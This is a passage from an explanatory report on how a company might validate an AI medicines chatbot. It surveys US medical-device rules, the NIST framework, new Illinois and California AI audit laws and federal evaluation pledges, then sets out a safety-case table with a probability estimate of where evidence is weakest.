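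In the United States, software for diagnosing or treating disease can count as a medical device, depending largely on what its maker says it is for. Makers of devices subject to design controls must validate the design, which means showing that the product meets users' needs and its intended use. This definition of validation is almost exactly the engineers' one. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks for different amounts of clinical evidence for different products. Many devices reach the market, often without a new clinical trial, because their makers have shown that they are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Guidance from an international forum of regulators that includes the FDA describes clinical validation as showing that software's output achieves its intended purpose in the target population, in the context of clinical care. Pharmacists' marks on written questions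 would be only part of the evidence for that.

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations demonstrate, before deployment, that a system is valid and reliable, and that they document how far the results may fail to generalise beyond the conditions of development. It also recommends involving independent assessors, or at least internal experts who did not build the system. The framework is voluntary unless a contract or another rule makes it compulsory.

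Illinois has gone further for the largest AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*) and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2028, developers must also undergo independent audits of their safety practices, which Edinger (2026), in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, describes as annual. These duties concern catastrophic risks from frontier models, so they probably don't apply to a small company that builds a medicines chatbot on someone else's model.

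Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains two California laws regulating AI auditors, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 2029, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law must register. Auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for what is being audited. The laws do not require developers to get an audit, though having one may reduce their liability.

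At the federal level, NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document in September pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The pledge is voluntary, but a bill called the Frontier Act would make independent evaluation compulsory for advanced developers. The bill was still a proposal in September, when *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026) described it.

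### The check as part of a safety argument

A company that has collected all this evidence still has to explain why it shows that the product is safe. Operators of nuclear plants and railways do this in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each claim. The main claims for the medicines chatbot might be these.

| Claim | Support from the pharmacists' check | Other evidence needed |
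|---|---|---|
| Qualified pharmacists would accept the answers | Strong, if fresh pharmacists mark new questions | Results for each group of users and type of question |
| The answers they accept are medically right | Partial | Checks against current medical evidence |
| The test questions resemble what people will ask | None | Questions from a pilot |
| People understand the answers and act on them safely | None | A trial with users |
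| Dangerous answers are rarer than a stated rate | Limited by the number of cases | Larger samples of risky questions, and monitoring |
| The company will notice a failure and stop it quickly | None | Incident reports and a rehearsed return to the old version |

The argument fails if any of the six claims is false. If the claims are independent and each has a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26 per cent. Hiring more pharmacists might reduce the chance that the first claim is false from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, but the overall chance would fall only to 23 per cent. The company would do better to spend the money on the claims it has barely examined.

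Writing the argument down also lets an outsider look for missing steps. METR (2026) reviewed one such argument, the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on models automating AI research. METR published its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. Someone reviewing the medicines company's argument might notice that its third claim rests on a pilot with only adult users, and ask what the chatbot tells parents.
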